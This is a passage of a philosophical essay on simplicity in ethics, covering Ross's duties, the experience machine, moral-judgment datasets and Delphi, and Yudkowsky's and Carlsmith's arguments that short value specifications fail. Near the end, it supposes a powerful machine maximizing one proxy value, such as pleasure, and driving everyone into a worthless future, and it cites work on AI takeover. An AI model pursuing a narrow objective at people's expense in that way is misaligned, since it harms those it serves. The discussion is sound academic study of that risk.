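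Showing that one of the supposedly basic duties depends on something else would be more damaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several cases that W. A. Pickard-Cambridge used against Ross in 1932. In one, Chuck promises to put a new string on Peter's violin by four o'clock the next day, but Peter falls ill and will never play again. In another, updated for the internet, Anne promises to send a poor man $100 in six months, and three months later he wins the lottery. Most people think neither promise still binds. A follower of Moore can explain this by saying that keeping either promise would no longer do much good.

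Ross answered that we have to interpret promises with common sense. Chuck and Peter both assumed that the promise would lapse if Peter could no longer play, and Anne promised to pay a poor man, but the lottery winner is no longer poor. A follower of Moore can ask why we interpret the promises this way, and the natural answer seems to be that keeping them would be pointless. Ross also agreed that a promise to visit a sick friend binds more strongly than a promise to go to the theatre, because what is promised is more valuable. We would expect this if promises matter because of the good they do.

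Ross gave his own counterexample. A dying man entrusts his property to a friend, who promises to give it to a third person. The third person knows nothing about this, and a fourth could make better use of the property. Giving it to the fourth person would disappoint nobody and would not weaken general trust in promises, but Ross thought it would be outrageous. Most readers will probably agree with him. Yet he had written elsewhere that we think of keeping a promise as bringing some pleasure or satisfaction to the person it was made to, and the dead man can't feel either. According to the encyclopedia, examples like these probably don't give either side a decisive advantage.

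Followers of Moore can also try to accommodate Ross's case by counting a broken promise as bad in itself. Their theory would then have one basic duty and an additional basic evil, so it would fit moral intuition better but be no simpler overall. Even if they derived fidelity from the duty to do good, they would have removed only one item from Ross's list, and would still have to derive gratitude, reparation and the duty not to injure people.

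## Simplicity if moral truth depends on what people value

When Pickard-Cambridge argued that Ross's list of duties was false and Ross defended it as true, both assumed there is a moral truth for the list to match. Zhao thinks the most natural defence of simple moral theories depends on the same assumption. On that defence, we should prefer simple theories because they are more likely to be true, for instance because many unrelated duties would be a coincidence. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths can't prefer simple theories for that reason.

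Zhao's argument doesn't apply to everyone who ties morality to human attitudes, because his "moral realism" includes truths that depend on minds. Someone who thinks moral truths are truths about what people value can still say a simple theory is more likely to be right, but she has to ask whether what people value is simple. Zhao observes that philosophers who see ethics as describing part of the natural world tend to like simple theories, because they think nature usually has simple explanations. Human concerns are part of nature too, but that is a weak reason to expect a short list of them.

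### Moral theory without moral truths

Error theorists think people who make moral claims are trying to describe facts that don't exist. On this view, "the surgeon must not kill" and "the surgeon may kill" are both untrue, so a simple moral theory is no more likely to be true than a complicated one. Non-cognitivists think moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval. A few general attitudes may be tidier than many specific ones, but they are no more likely to match any facts.

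Quasi-realists, such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, are non-cognitivists who want to keep talking about moral truth. On their view, to say that it is true that cruelty is wrong is just to say that cruelty is wrong. They could try to restate the argument about coincidence without mentioning moral facts, by saying that injury, promise-breaking and ingratitude are more likely to all be wrong if one feature makes acts wrong than if there are many separate duties.

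Zhao doubts that they can, because the argument requires degrees of confidence in moral claims. Michael Smith pointed out that disapproval varies only in strength, and its strength already represents how wrong an act seems. Someone can be certain that stealing a pen is slightly wrong and only half convinced that eating meat is seriously wrong. The strength of her disapproval can't represent both how wrong she thinks these acts are and how sure she is. Nicholas Makins suggests that her confidence is how free her attitude is of ambivalence. Zhao replies that the argument also needs confidence in one moral claim given another, and that there is no obvious reason why ambivalence should obey Bayes' theorem.

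Zhao presents these as obstacles, not a proof. People are plainly surer of some moral claims than others, so non-cognitivists have to explain moral confidence whether or not they care about simplicity. If they succeed, they may well be able to use the argument about coincidence too.

### Reasons other than truth

An anti-realist might want a simple theory because it is more convenient than ordinary moral judgments, which are messy and sometimes contradict one another. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who felt bound both to join the French Resistance and to stay with his mother, and who might have judged both that he should go and that he shouldn't. But Zhao points out that people make most everyday moral judgments without effort, whereas applying utilitarianism can take a lot of calculation. Convenience also seems to be the wrong sort of reason to believe, for example, that one may kill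 one person to save five. And while a realist can weigh simplicity against fit by asking how each affects a theory's probability, an anti-realist has no obvious way to weigh convenience against fit, so convenience might only break ties.

Shelly Kagan's objection to "dangling distinctions" suggests a moral reason to prefer simpler theories. A distinction dangles if a theory treats it as important and nothing more general explains why. A slaveholder might find that skin colour perfectly predicts his intuitions about whom he must help, but that wouldn't justify relying on skin colour. Kagan thinks the distinction between doing harm and allowing it dangles too. An anti-realist could reject all such distinctions because it is unfair to treat similar cases differently. The resulting theory would probably be simpler.

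Zhao answers that most people accept some of these distinctions even after reflection. They think someone who lets a stranger drown is callous but someone who drowns him is a monster, and they may be surer of this than of any general ban on dangling distinctions. Consequentialists also have a dangling distinction, between producing the most good and failing to. Kagan could say that one is better than several, but that would be an appeal to simplicity, and an anti-realist wanted to use the ban to justify such appeals.

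The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who was not a realist, had a personal reason for wanting general principles. He wished to be "whole and interconnected". Zhao objects that moral judgments concern what other people should do and when to blame them. If everyone else in a group wants to go to the park, it would be wrong for one member to insist on a film because he prefers it. Similarly, someone who became a utilitarian because he likes simplicity shouldn't condemn people for refusing to kill one person to save five.

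This objection may prove too much, because an anti-realist who condemned slavery in a society that accepted it was also insisting on an attitude that most people around him didn't share. Zhao could say that hatred of slavery is more than a taste, unlike a fondness for tidy theories. That seems right, but an anti-realist would have to explain the difference without saying that slavery is wrong regardless of what people value.

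### Whether an attitude can be a bias

Zhao concludes that without realism, moral philosophers can still repair local inconsistencies but probably can't justify rejecting large parts of common morality for the sake of a simpler theory. Huemer reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. His case for revising common morality depends on identifying biases, which lead people away from the moral truth. If moral truth were whatever a society accepts, its members could only remove contradictions from their norms. If it were whatever fits a person's own attitudes, she should adopt the consistent set of principles closest to those attitudes. In both cases, most people's principles would stay close to conventional morality.

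Huemer uses Singer's discussion of infanticide to illustrate the problem. Singer gives little weight to the common horror of infanticide because evolution would have made people protective of babies, babies look helpless, and thinkers as refined as Plato and Aristotle approved of killing deformed infants. Huemer sees a tension between this argument and Singer's sympathy for non-cognitivism. If morality is based only on people's attitudes, learning where the horror came from doesn't show that it is misleading.

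Huemer's claim is convincing about views that appeal to people's present attitudes. But some philosophers who tie morality to attitudes appeal to what people would value if they were better informed and their attitudes were more coherent. On such a view, a bias is an influence that would not survive the improvement. Suppose a man disapproves of gay couples adopting only because he believes that their children suffer. If he would stop disapproving once he saw good evidence that they don't, his disapproval is a mistake by his own standards. A few false beliefs can support a great many attitudes, so this kind of correction could change common morality considerably. (Zhao would count this view as realist, because there is a fact about what the man would value. Huemer would not, because the fact depends on the man's attitudes.)

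How much would change depends on what people are like. Someone who knew everything about the surgeon's patients might still refuse to kill one to save five. Improving people's values favours simple theories only if "coherent" means more than "free of contradictions", since a person can care about twenty things without contradicting herself. If it means "unified", the definition favours simplicity from the start. Bennett might welcome unifying his values, but someone who doesn't want that could ask why it counts as an improvement.

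### The charge of distortion

If morality depends on what people value, simplifying it may be a way of getting it wrong. The argument is:

1. What is good for a person depends on what she cares about, perhaps after reflection.
2. So a theory of what is good for her is a description of what she cares about, and the standard for a description is accuracy.
3. She cares about many things, and not only as means to one of them.
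4. A description that leaves out some of these things is inaccurate, however simple it is.
5. So a theory that is simple because it leaves some of them out is wrong, and if she came to care only about what it includes, her values would have changed.

The third premise is a psychological claim that could be false of some people. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral pluralism* (1998) gives a general reason to expect something like it to be true. Morality serves many purposes connected with a wide range of human interests, so a theory built around one consideration is unlikely to account for all the resulting values.

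A description of what someone values can be short without omitting anything. "She wants her children to do well" covers thousands of specific wishes and may leave none out. The argument only rules out dropping a concern to make the description shorter. A systematizer who lets simplicity overrule an outlying intuition does something similar, though this is defensible if he has independent evidence that the intuition is a mistake about what the person values.

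### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine tests whether pleasure is all people want from their own lives. In his 1974 version, a person in the machine thinks she is writing a great novel or making a friend, but she is floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. While inside, she doesn't know she has plugged in. Others can use machines too, so she needn't stay outside to help them. If only pleasure makes a life good for the person who lives it, she should plug in permanently.

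Most people say they wouldn't enter Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put the case to 79 students, and 84% preferred reality. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 13% would enter and 77% would not (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*). The obvious explanation is that people care about contact with reality and about actually achieving things, which hedonism leaves out.

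A hedonist can fairly reply that wanting something doesn't make it good for you, unless he thinks that a person's good depends on what she cares about. In that case, he has to show that people don't really care about reality, or wouldn't if they thought more clearly.

Some experiments seem to help him. Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave it. Only 3 of 24 chose to leave when their real life would be in a maximum-security prison, but half did when it would be the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard suggested that people who refuse to plug in are showing status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), he also mentions aversion to risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third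 of the students who chose reality in Weijers's test gave reasons that ignored Nozick's stipulations, such as a fear that the machine might break down.

Weijers designed a case to reduce these influences. A stranger, Boris, has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences, and must choose where to spend the rest. About 55% of participants thought he should choose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's case. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributes 12 of those points, less than a third, to neutralizing the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other irrelevant factors.

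Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that most of these choices also fit the view that people care about both pleasure and reality. Suppose contact with reality is worth as much to a woman as 3 units of pleasure, and the machine would give her 9 units. If her real life contains 7 units of pleasure, it is worth 10 to her and she should stay in it. If she is in prison and her real life contains only 1 unit, it is worth 4 and she should plug in, though she is still not a hedonist.

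Rowland therefore changed Boris's choice so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 participants said he should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. It adds that even if Boris were almost certain of hedonism, he should choose reality here, because he would lose no pleasure and reality might turn out to matter. But Rowland also asked participants to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference, and most said reality matters in itself. These answers don't show how much people care about reality, but the charge of distortion only requires that they care about it somewhat.

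Some of what looks like concern for reality may be concern for particular people. In Weijers's later experiment, 42% of participants thought they should accept a place in a machine, but 68% did when their family and friends had already plugged into machines of their own. This is awkward for anyone who thinks reality matters most, but it doesn't clearly help the hedonist. The machine would have supplied enhanced versions of the same family and friends, and someone who refuses the substitutes apparently cares about more than how her life feels. (She might instead be thinking of her duties to her family, although the instructions told participants to ignore effects on other people.)

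Attachment to the status quo isn't always a bias. A woman may want to keep her own marriage and work rather than exchange them for others that are equally pleasant. If her good depends on what she would value on reflection, this attachment is a bias only if she would give it up once she understood it. The experiments recorded people's answers to a single question, so they didn't test whether people would give up such attachments. They also don't show that hedonism is wrong about everyone, since some people would plug into the experience machine.

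### Williams and Wolf against theory

Bernard Williams thought that systematic theories distort ethics generally, not just accounts of a good life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he held that ethical life is too untidy for any systematic theory to capture. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he complained that theorists tend to assume we have too many ethical ideas, some of which may be prejudices. He thought our problem was having too few, and that we should hold on to as many as we can.

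*The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* presents his work as recovering neglected parts of a long and complicated ethical tradition, but also as rejecting what he called "the morality system", which he had inherited from the same tradition. He thought this system threatened a mature ethical life. Someone can agree with him about the value of having many ethical ideas and still discard the idea that wives should obey their husbands, but she needs a better reason than that this would make her morality simpler.

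*Two levels of pluralism* (Susan Wolf, 1992) describes pluralism as the view that several irreducible values or principles matter morally and that no complete rational ordering of them exists. Some moral questions might then have no uniquely correct answer. If so, the longing for a single theory that answers all of them is suspect, because our values may not make such a theory possible. A systematizer could reply that explaining why people want a unified theory doesn't show that there isn't one. That is a fair reply from someone who thinks moral truth is independent of what people value. But if moral truth depends on what people value, the systematizer needs evidence that their values have the order he wants to find in them.

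### Practical reasons for simple rules

People who care about many things still have good reasons to live by simple rules. They must be able to learn and apply their rules, a point of Hare's that doesn't depend on utilitarianism. They also need to predict what others will do. A man going for a check-up wants to know that the surgeon won't kill him, and he can be more confident of this if surgeons follow the rule "never kill patients for their organs" than if they weigh every relevant consideration.

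Simple rules also make special pleading harder. Huemer notes that someone has a motive to believe that letting people die isn't as bad as killing them if she would otherwise have to give away a lot of money. A person with such a motive will look for an exception that covers her own case. Suppose she has a 10% chance of persuading herself that any given exception applies to her, and that these chances are independent. She will then find an excuse 19% of the time if the rule has two exceptions and 65% of the time if it has ten.

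Zhao's objections to convenience are weaker if moral truth depends on what people value. Convenience can then be a reason to adopt a rule, and it need not be evidence that an act is right. People can also weigh a rule's simplicity against its drawbacks by asking what they care about. For example, they can compare the security a flat ban on killing gives patients with the few lives a more complicated rule might save.

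But a simple rule doesn't require a simple account of what matters. A hospital board's members might care about survival, trust, fairness and consent, and still adopt a one-line rule. "Do whatever produces the most good" is just as short, but people who try to follow it are hard to predict and may deceive themselves in the way that worried Hare. In the transplant case, the practical reasons for simplicity favour a flat ban on killing patients, which agrees with the common verdict.

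## Whether people's moral judgments follow a short pattern

Whether people's moral judgments follow a short pattern is partly an empirical question. If they do, a simple theory could match all but a very few considered judgments.

### The argument from learning

Many particularists doubt that right acts have anything in common that one could state without using moral words. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) argue against this view in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. In their example, we learn that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we decide that she was right. Finally we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first verdict. Non-moral information changes our minds each time. The argument runs roughly as follows:

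1. Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way.
2. People learn the words "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
3. They can then apply the words to new acts, and other people usually understand them.
4. They couldn't do this if the acts they call right had no non-moral pattern in common.
5. So there is such a pattern.

A particularist could reject the fourth step and say that people learn to recognize moral features, such as cruelty. But people also learn "cruel" from a finite number of examples, so the same question arises for that word. The argument seems strong against anyone who thinks there is no pattern at all.

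Systematizers need more than this, because they want a short rule that someone can state, and a learnable pattern can still be long. Suppose a child hears 20 moral verdicts a day for 20 years, or 146,000 in all, and that these are a random sample of the cases she will meet. A standard result in learning theory implies that if she finds any rule of up to 10,000 bits that fits all the verdicts, she can be at least 95% confident that it will be wrong in no more than 5% of new cases. A 10,000-bit rule is 50 times as long as the 200-bit principle imagined earlier. If she was also born expecting some patterns and not others, she could learn an even longer one.

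### Neural networks as a reply

A cautious particularist can accept that there is a pattern and still deny that good moral thinking depends on principles. Dancy has suggested that neural networks could help explain how this is possible. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, and the network can then classify new cases without being given a rule.

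In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) describes simple networks that classify moral cases. They are an early illustration of Dancy's suggestion, but Guarini uses them to question it. He is interested in standards short and simple enough for a person to survey. He thinks that people compare two cases by judging how similar they are in several respects, and that pro tanto principles are attempts to put those respects into words. So a list like Ross's might describe part of what someone is doing when she classifies cases, even if she consults no principles.

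A trained network is also a formula, though usually a very long one, so its success is compatible with Jackson, Pettit and Smith's conclusion. But it undermines the inference that if people can learn something, they could write it down.

### Fifteen million decisions about a car

One can find out how long the pattern is by comparing short formulas with a network on the same judgments. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) did this in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, using data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not avoid killing someone. The site collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. Agrawal and colleagues used the 15,226,477 in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

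Their simplest models gave each group a value *v* and predicted that the proportion of people who would save the group on the left was

e<sup>*v*(left)</sup>/(e<sup>*v*(left)</sup> + e<sup>*v*(right)</sup>).

If the left group has a value of 2 and the right group a value of 1, the formula predicts that 73% of people will save the left group. A "utilitarian" model gave a separate weight to each of 20 types of character, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs, and added up the weights. The name is loose, since this model can give a doctor more weight than a homeless person. A "deontological" model had only two weights, one against making the car swerve and one against saving people who were crossing illegally. A third model combined the first two.

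They also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 weights. With little data it did worse than the simple models, but with enough data it overtook them, so the simple models were missing something systematic.

To find out what the combined model was missing, Agrawal and colleagues compared it with the network's predictions instead of participants' actual decisions, because the network had smoothed out oddities in the data. The decision that the combined model predicted worst was probably one of these oddities. In a choice between killing four people and killing a dog and three cats, 99.4% of 649 participants were recorded as choosing to kill the people. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did.

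The two disagreed most about cases where the car was heading towards a person crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. The model's penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal, so it often predicted that people would let the car hit the person. Most people chose to save the person. The researchers added a principle favouring humans over animals, and five more for contrasts such as young and old, male and female, and fat and fit. In later rounds they added factors for doctors and pregnant women, and for combinations of factors.

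The table gives each model's accuracy on decisions the researchers kept out of its training. The last column converts their measure of fit into the number of bits needed to record one decision with the model's help. Without a model, recording a choice between two options takes one bit.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Bits per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 2 | 63.0% | 0.94 |
| Utilitarian | 20 | 71.9% | 0.84 |
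| Combined | 22 | 75.6% | 0.76 |
| Combined, with six contrasts | 28 | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| Final model | 211 | 76.8% | 0.72 |
| Neural network | Over 3,000 | 76.8% | 0.72 |

No model could be right every time, because people facing the same dilemma disagreed. The best a model could do is predict the majority's choice in every dilemma, which would have been right 80.4% of the time. This limit is slightly too high because it was calculated from the same answers it predicts. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the combined model, with only 22 weights, achieves 84% of the possible improvement over guessing.

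The other 189 weights raise accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, so a systematizer could reasonably be pleased with the shorter model. Measured by description length, however, the longer model is much better for a record of 15 million decisions. The extra weights save about 0.04 bits per decision, or roughly 580,000 bits over the whole dataset, and storing them at 32 bits each takes only about 6,000 bits. For fewer than about 160,000 decisions, the shorter model would be better. The length of the best summary of people's judgments therefore depends partly on how many judgments it covers.

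The experiment also made the pattern easier to state. The website had already sorted pedestrians into types, and 42 numbers described each dilemma completely, so the models did not have to recognize a broken promise or an insult. Everyday moral problems are more varied. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (2025) sorted dilemmas that people had posted online into 29 types, and a driverless car hitting pedestrians is not typical of them. Quick choices on a website also differ from carefully considered judgments.

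### Delphi

The Delphi project used ordinary sentences instead of a fixed list of factors. Its developers described it first in a preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), and later in a journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans. On situations it had not seen in training, its verdicts matched people's 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, scored 79.5% without any examples.

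Jiang and colleagues contrast this approach with giving a machine a few principles to apply. Principles conflict, as "it is wrong to lie" and "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones" do when the truth would hurt a relative. Machines have also had trouble applying abstract rules to messy situations. Learning from examples also leaves less room for the researchers' own moral opinions. Delphi's verdicts could change with new information, much as ours do in the case of the broken promise. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

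The model reached 86.9% accuracy with a thousandth of the training examples. This doesn't show that the pattern is short, because the model had already learned a great deal from other text, including that bears are dangerous to children. The model's size doesn't show that the pattern is long, either, since a much shorter program might give the same verdicts.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) doubts that anyone could tell whether Delphi's training examples were a representative sample of moral situations. It also objects that the examples mix moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy, which is medical advice, and told Mormons not to drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Even if morality, prudence and religion each follow a short pattern, a system trained on all three might need a long one.

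Delphi's verdicts could also be erratic. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Delphi had apparently not learned whatever pattern people follow in judging extravagance. It could fail in this way and still be highly accurate on situations like those in its training data, because few people have recorded opinions about spending $15 million on presents.

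Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by giving it about 8,000 statements that some group has a particular human right. Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, but 6% of those about socioeconomic groups such as poor or homeless people. The researchers had expected some prejudice from a system that learns only from people's verdicts, and they recommend correcting it with general principles, as in reflective equilibrium. They also built a version that combines Delphi's verdicts with ten general moral rules to find the judgment that leaves the fewest contradictions.

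### Short lists of features against language models

In a more recent comparison, the short description seems to do better. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, asked 101 people whether they blamed, supported or were neutral about the acts in 300 scenarios. The scenarios covered euthanasia, killing to protect someone, two kinds of lying, stealing and illegal protest. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night, and 59% supported him. A program grouped scenarios that had received similar verdicts. A language model then listed short yes-or-no features of each group, such as "armed attacker", and the program learned a weight for each feature.

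The weighted features matched the majority verdict about 60% of the time, while the same language models matched it about 30% of the time when asked for a verdict directly.

The comparison favored the program, which learned its weights from the survey, while the language models got only instructions. Random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, so an average of 30% suggests a problem with the instructions or the scoring. Morlat and colleagues also report scores between 41% and 64% for one of the models. None of the three models was among the strongest of 2025. Only about 17 people judged each scenario, so some of the majorities could easily have gone the other way. The result shows that a short list of features captures something about how context changes people's verdicts, but it is weak evidence that such a list predicts those verdicts better than a large model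 could.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger language models agree closely with the average preferences in the Moral Machine data, but express those preferences almost without exception where people are divided. If 70% of people would save the younger pedestrian, a model that always does so matches the majority but misrepresents the other 30%. A short rule with no weights would have the same fault.

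The large models may also contain a short pattern. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that identified a few broad moral concerns from weighted sums of a model's internal activity. But it also cites evidence that models' verdicts on particular cases don't always match the abstract principles they express. Finding a few general concerns inside a model therefore doesn't show that its verdicts follow from them.

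### Prediction and correctness

These studies measure how compressible people's judgments are, not whether those judgments are correct. Two of the factors that Agrawal and colleagues found show the difference.

When a car was heading towards a boy crossing the road illegally and could swerve into an old man crossing legally, 64% of people saved the boy. When each of them had an adult man beside him, only 52% saved the boy's side. When the boy's side was crossing legally and the old man's side illegally, adding the men made no difference. People seem to excuse children who break the rules when no adult is with them, and most legal systems do something similar.

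The other factor concerns criminals. The model predicted better when it did not give them the priority over animals that it gave other humans. In a follow-up experiment in which the car was heading towards a person crossing legally, 88% of participants saved a homeless man over a dog, but only 65% saved a criminal over a dog.

Both factors made the model longer and more accurate. The first looks like a moral distinction that a simpler theory might miss, while the second looks like a prejudice that a good theory should leave out, but nothing in the predictions distinguishes them. A systematizer can't dismiss both as noise, because the researchers found them again with new participants. For the children, however, they found a difference in only three of the four comparisons where they expected one.

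Whether people's moral judgments can be described briefly matters more directly if moral truth depends on what people value. Even then, someone who learned that she had ranked a criminal below a dog might be ashamed and take it back. If moral truth depends on the attitudes she would have if she were better informed and more coherent, the relevant description is of the judgments she would keep, and it could be much shorter or longer than a description of her first answers.

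## Compressing human values into a few principles for machines

Someone who builds a machine to act on people's values needs more than accurate predictions of their verdicts, because a powerful machine could bring about situations that nobody has ever judged. If human values fit into a few principles, the designers could write those principles down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks they don't fit. The argument of Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) runs roughly as follows:

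1. Evolution gave people many separate desires because these once helped their ancestors reproduce, and people now want the objects of those desires for their own sake.
2. So a short specification of human values would leave some of them out.
3. A powerful machine would pursue only the values in its specification.
4. Some values are such that a future without them would be almost worthless, however much it contained of the others.
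5. So a short specification could easily lead to an almost worthless future.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A machine with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best experience and replay it forever. Another machine might give people the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends without any discoveries or friends, as Nozick's experience machine does. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be ruinous, but not that this is true of every value.

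Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an online reference page, supports the second step with the philosopher William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, which includes knowledge, friendship, beauty and freedom. Its thesis is that nobody could encode the list in one page of computer code. The difficulty comes partly from the number of items and partly from how hard they are to define. A definition of friendship, for instance, would have to exclude a flatterer who is paid to be pleasant.

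Huemer treated the evolutionary origin of an intuition as a reason to distrust it. Yudkowsky accepts that intuitions evolved but doesn't distrust them for that reason, because any standard people could use to improve on their evolved values is also in human brains. He is happy for the future to be strange, but he thinks it will be strange in a good way only if something in it still values that kind of strangeness.

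### Whether reflection would simplify values

A systematizer can agree that people's present desires are complicated and still think that their correct values are simple. Evolution also explains why some people can't stop gambling, but nobody would include that compulsion in a specification of human values. Boredom might be similar. Someone who gets bored easily may wish she didn't and, after thinking about it, see no reason to want boredom for its own sake. The argument from evolution therefore also needs the premise that much of the complexity would remain after reflection.

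One defence of the premise that human values are not simple is that very few possible sets of values are, so we would need strong evidence to expect ours to be among them. But how simple a person's values turn out to be depends on how they reflect. Someone who starts with a strong intuition that morality is simple may discard whatever doesn't fit, while someone who fears losing her values will try to keep them all from the start. Both could reach reflective equilibrium, one with a single value and the other with twenty. A machine's designers would then have to decide whose values to specify.

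A simple, correct moral theory would help a machine's designers only if they knew what it was. Even committed utilitarians would have to settle questions that rarely matter in ordinary life, such as whether two identical copies of a happy mind are worth twice as much as one. As long as the designers are unsure, an accurate specification has to describe their uncertainty, and that description could be long.

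In *Future-proof ethics* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a case for basing ethics on a few principles. He looks for ethical views that people would still endorse after much more thought. He argues that convenience, fashion and disgust distort many intuitions, and that someone who relies on only a few intuitions can examine each one thoroughly. He also compares ethics with physics, where the law of gravitation predicts unfamiliar cases much better than guesswork does. His principles are that every sentient being counts, and that benefits and harms to different beings have consistent weights, so enough small benefits can outweigh any harm.

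Karnofsky defends the last claim in a dialogue, *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics* (2022), with this example:

| Option | Result |
|---|---|
| Day | One person gets a day at the beach |
| Hours | A second person gets a few hours at the beach |
| Safety | The second person avoids a one-in-100-million risk of dying young |
| Gamble | A one-in-100-million chance that 100 million people each get a day at the beach |

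Day is better than Hours, and Hours is better than Safety, since people accept a larger risk of death when they drive three miles to a beach. Gamble is as good as Day, because someone who didn't know which of the 100 million people would get the single day would have the same chance of a day at the beach either way. So Gamble is better than Safety. If we remove the one-in-100-million chance from both, then 100 million days at the beach are worth more than one person's life.

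Each comparison is plausible, but the final step is open to question, and the conclusion is much less familiar than the choices that led to it. Someone might accept tiny risks on everyone's behalf and still refuse to let a particular person die so that others can enjoy the beach. Karnofsky could answer that if one result is better than another, it remains better when it is certain.

Karnofsky himself has reservations. He applies these principles to decisions such as where to donate and keeps separate rules about honesty and promises. A machine with only the principles would lack those rules, so its designers would also have to specify where the principles apply.

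In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) find a similar gap in three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems. They think the books' general principles invite a radical sacrifice of human interests, while the practical proposals are fairly conservative. A human author can choose not to follow a principle to its conclusion, but a machine would need some instruction not to.

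### Ordinary and extreme cases

A short rule can match people's values in every ordinary case and still fail badly in an extreme one. Arbital uses happiness and freedom as an example, since people who pursue one usually get some of the other. The invented scores below, from 0 to 10, show how the two can diverge. The last column gives each life's overall value, assuming a life is only as good as the lower of its two scores.

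| Life | Pleasure | Freedom | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and overworked | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Steady but dull | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Comfortable | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Flourishing | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Permanently drugged | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Among the first four lives, pleasure and freedom have a correlation of 0.98, and the rule "more pleasure is better" ranks the lives correctly. Adding the fifth life lowers the correlation to about −0.05. A machine that maximized pleasure would choose the fifth life for everyone, although it is the worst of the five.

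"More freedom is better" also ranks the first four lives correctly, so we can't use the ordinary cases to decide which rule to trust. Preferring the shorter rule doesn't help, because these two are equally short and the correct rule, which mentions both goods, is longer. Karnofsky's comparison with gravity assumes we have found the right simple law, and physicists could test their law on new cases.

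An imperfect correlation isn't always very harmful. Suppose two measures follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. A life four standard deviations above average on one measure will, on average, be 3.6 above average on the other, which is still excellent. The danger comes when a machine can create kinds of life to which the old correlation doesn't apply. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith 2024) defines value fragility in terms of extreme optimization, under which slightly different values lead in importantly different directions. A machine with less power, or one that stopped when things were good enough, might never reach the fifth life.

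How bad the result is also depends on how values combine. If we added pleasure and freedom instead of taking the lower score, the drugged life would score 10, higher than two of the ordinary lives. Leaving out freedom would still be a mistake, but not a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's fourth step therefore requires at least some values whose loss the others can't make up for. Consciousness is plausibly such a value, since a world where nobody experiences anything seems to have lost everything. This is less obvious for boredom, and a hedonist would deny it for freedom.

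*On the fragility of values* adds that fully specified values are fairly robust. If a machine had all the right values and one extra goal that barely interfered with them, the world would still be good. On this view, the fragile part is the initial definition of the values. One reply in the discussion is that a machine can also produce things it doesn't aim at, as the modern economy produces carbon dioxide. Freedom might survive this way if it remained useful for making people happy, but the happiest life in the table has no freedom.

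### Inferring values from behaviour

Designers could try having a machine infer values from what people do instead of writing them down, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The machine looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each act in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an early argument for the method by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, that a reward function is often a much simpler description of behaviour than a list of what to do in each situation.

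But people also make mistakes, so the machine has to infer how they decide as well as what they value. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They call whatever turns values into behaviour a planner. If *R* is a person's reward function, *p* is her planner and *π* is her behaviour in every possible situation, then *p*(*R*) = *π*. For any *R*, however absurd, some planner would produce the same *π*.

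In their poker example, Alice can only call or fold. She has a strong hand that only an unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and is relying on the odds. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infers from his confidence that he will. Her values would then be exactly the opposite. The table shows three other ways to explain the call, leaving her beliefs aside.

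| Value of calling | Value of folding | How Alice decides |
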